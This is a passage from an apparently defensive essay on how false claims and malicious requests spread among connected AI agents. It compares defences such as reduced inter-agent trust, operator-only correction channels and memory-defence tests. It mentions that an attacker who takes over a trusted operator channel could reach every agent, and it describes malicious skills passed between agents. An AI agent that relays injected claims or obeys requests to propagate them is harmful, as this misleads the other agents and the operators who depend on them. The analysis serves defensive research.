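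Such limits reduce the damage each influenced agent can do, but the approval list doesn't include sending a message to another agent or saving a note. An operator could therefore follow the whole list and leave R unchanged. The advice on agent protocols from the Agentic AI Foundation and the IETF is more relevant because it covers text that agents receive through those protocols, but neither body recommends a limit on how far a message may travel.

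### What agents lose when they distrust one another

People connect agents so that the agents can share work and correct each other, but a defence that blocks false messages can also block true ones. Suppose a false claim has an R of 1.6 and its correction has an R of 1.4. If every agent ignores half of what the others send, these fall to 0.8 and 0.7, and neither message keeps spreading. Agents that already believe the claim may then go on believing it.

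Agents that ignored each other would lose the benefit of corrections, which were the most effective defence in *False Belief Dissemination*. They would also lose the occasional restraint seen in the Hugging Face incident, where one agent's objection stopped another's plan.

An operator can avoid part of the problem by sending corrections directly to every agent through a channel only the operator can use, so the corrections don't have to spread by themselves. But because agents must trust that channel, an attacker who gained control of it could reach all of them at once, as with Moltbook's check-in file.

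Lin and colleagues propose a useful test for defences of memory:

U ≥ u_min > U_∅

Here U is how well the agent performs with the defence, u_min is the lowest acceptable score, and U_∅ is its score with the relevant memory switched off. A defence fails if the agent would do just as well without the memory. The same test could apply to connections between agents. GPT-4.1's score of 24.7% with full isolation is poor, but only a comparison with the same model working alone would show whether connecting the agents was still worthwhile.

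The defences that interfere least with honest messages target something those messages rarely contain. The warning paragraph in *Mind Viruses*, for example, targeted requests to pass something on. Even that defence does some harm when an honest agent discovers a malicious skill and asks every agent it meets to uninstall it and warn others, because the honest warning is also a request to pass something on.
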